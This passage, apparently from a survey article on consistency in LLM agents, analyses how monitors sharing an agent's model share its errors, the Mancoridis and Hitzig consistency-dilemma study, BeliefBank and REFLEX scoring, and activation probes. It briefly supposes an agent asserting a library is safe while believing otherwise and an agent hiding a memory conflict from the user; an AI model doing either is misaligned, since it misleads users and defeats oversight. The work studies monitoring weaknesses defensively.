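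Some conflicts have no single correct resolution. For example, a user may have given two incompatible preferences without saying when each applies. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests whether agents notice such a conflict, reason about its cause and ask for the missing information. Some of its tests supply the relevant evidence, to distinguish failures of reasoning from failures of retrieval. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent a memory and a stored procedure that disagree, for example about which server to use, and records which one the agent follows and whether it tells the user about the conflict. If the agent doesn't tell the user, the user has no chance to correct a wrong choice.

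When a system resolves a contradiction between two entries in its memory, it should keep the one it rejects. *PACMI* keeps superseded records because they are still the right answers to questions about the past, such as what the agent believed on Monday.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A monitor built from the same model as the agent shares its weights and training data. If that data included an outdated claim that a software library is safe, the agent may repeat the claim and the monitor may approve it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated separately.

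Suppose the agent and the monitor each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If w is the probability that both are wrong, they are both right with probability 0.6 + w. Among the cases where they agree, the share of wrong answers is therefore

w / (0.6 + 2w)

If the errors are independent, w is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The table compares this with errors that often coincide and errors that always do:

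| Errors | Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | Wrong answers among agreements | Agent's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 64% | 68% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Often coincide | 15% | 75% | 90% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Always coincide | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

If the agent's and monitor's errors are independent, agreement between them reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 5.9%. If their errors always coincide, the chance remains 20%, and the monitor's answer adds no information. The two agree 68% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second, so a developer who judged monitors by agreement rate would choose the one that makes the same errors as the agent.

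When the agent and the monitor disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In this example, they are equally likely to be wrong, so replacing the agent's answers with the monitor's would fix as many answers as it broke. The system needs more evidence before it makes a repair.

Using a different company's model as the monitor may help less than expected. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites studies in which leading models often made highly correlated mistakes and converged on similar faulty reasoning. Other studies it cites found that models tend to favour their own writing when they judge it, which is another reason a monitor made from the agent's own model might approve the agent's work.

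### One model as generator and evaluator

Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often a model's output is consistent with its later judgment of that output. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then tries to solve the new question. In others, it writes a deliberately incomplete explanation or lists the attributes of an example, then judges its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then answered that the line did not have all those attributes.

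They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts, with 3,951 test cases in total. Because some tests are easier to pass by guessing, they adjusted each agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance:

adjusted score = (C − p) / (1 − p)

On a yes-or-no test, where p is 0.5, agreement in 75% of cases gives a score of 0.5. The scores varied widely between models and tests. Random variation explains little of this difference, because when the researchers ran 200 cases five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs for each case gave its most common result.

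They then compared the scores with how often each model repeated doctor-confirmed medical mistakes connected with a concept. They controlled for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The estimated coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a score 0.2 higher goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. For example, a model that repeats 30% of the mistakes would repeat about 35% if its score were 0.2 higher.

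Mancoridis and Hitzig describe a *consistency dilemma*. Developers want a model to apply a concept the same way when it writes code and when it reviews that code, since otherwise the review is hard to interpret. But in Mancoridis and Hitzig's medical test, the models that applied concepts most consistently were also more prone to known mistakes.

The correlation rests on only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It also disappears within each model, where the coefficient falls to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a developer can't use the score to find the subjects a particular model is most likely to get wrong.

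The correlation also becomes much weaker without one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that readily approves whatever it reads could score well on this test and also overlook missing warnings in medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. If that tendency explains the result, the dilemma is less general than its name suggests, but approving too readily is still a serious problem in a self-check.

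### Consistent answers that are vague or false

A system can also avoid contradictions by believing very little. BeliefBank's consistency score counts only constraints whose condition the system accepts. If the system denied that a poodle is a dog, a bird or anything else, it would have no such constraints to violate. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or some other animal with a tail". A system then violates a rule if it accepts that a poodle has a tail but denies that it is a dog or any other animal with a tail.

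A system that denied every sentence would still satisfy these reverse rules, and only the weights on the model's original answers would penalise it. REFLEX guards against this more directly by pairing each sentence with its negation and penalising a system that rejects both. It also requires at least one answer to every multiple-choice question. These rules prevent a system from denying everything, but not from choosing the false sentence in each pair.

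Training for consistency has the same weakness, so Pres and colleagues keep the usual objective, which rewards helpfulness and specificity, alongside the consistency term. Alternatively, they add consistency training afterwards and limit how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.

This is a good answer to the objection about vagueness. If specific answers earn a higher reward, a model that stays consistent by saying "it depends how you use it" earns less. It is a weaker answer to the objection about falsehood, because a specific answer can sound helpful and still be wrong. Keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour may also preserve its earlier errors. To discourage consistent falsehood, the training has to reward accuracy too, which requires information about what is true. Pres and colleagues recognise this for stated confidence, noting that a model can't determine by itself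 whether its answers were correct.

They also do not establish how much useful flexibility a model would lose. The coding agent may rightly omit a lock in a script with one thread and include one in a web server with many. A consistency rule that checked only whether locks were present would treat this difference as a fault.

### Checks from outside the model

A probe is only partly independent of the agent it monitors. It doesn't rely on the agent's words, but it reads the activations of the same network. If the agent believes the library is unsafe but says it is safe, a probe might expose the difference. If the agent believes something false, an accurate probe will detect that belief but won't show that it is false. Probes also require labelled examples, access to the model's activations, and recalibration when the context changes.

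Checking the agent's answers with a different model needs only a second set of calls, and even a less accurate model may be worth using if its errors are more independent of the agent's. Suppose the second model is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the agent's 20%. They are both wrong in 6% of cases and both right in 56%, so 9.7% of their agreements are wrong, compared with 16.7% for the more accurate monitor whose errors often coincide with the agent's. However, the less accurate model raises more false alarms: it disagrees with a correct answer in 24% of all cases, compared with 5% for the monitor with shared errors. Developers can estimate how often two models are wrong together by asking both a set of questions with known answers, although the estimate may not hold for the agent's own project.

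A test run, an official document or a person who knows the project can correct a belief that every model shares. In a small BeliefBank trial, a person corrected all the false beliefs, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, F1 and consistency had each risen by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections, because the solver used the corrections to repair other beliefs. But someone had to recognise which beliefs were false, which is harder when they concern an unfamiliar software library than when they concern a familiar animal such as a poodle.

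Testing every belief would be slow, so it makes sense to test only beliefs that have lost their support and disagreements that affect the code. The coding agent could run a stress test on release 5 before it removes the lock or changes Monday's note. Where possible, the test should come from the library's developers or another independent source. If the agent wrongly believes that only writing data is dangerous, its own test may never read and write at the same time, and passing it would seem to confirm the mistake.
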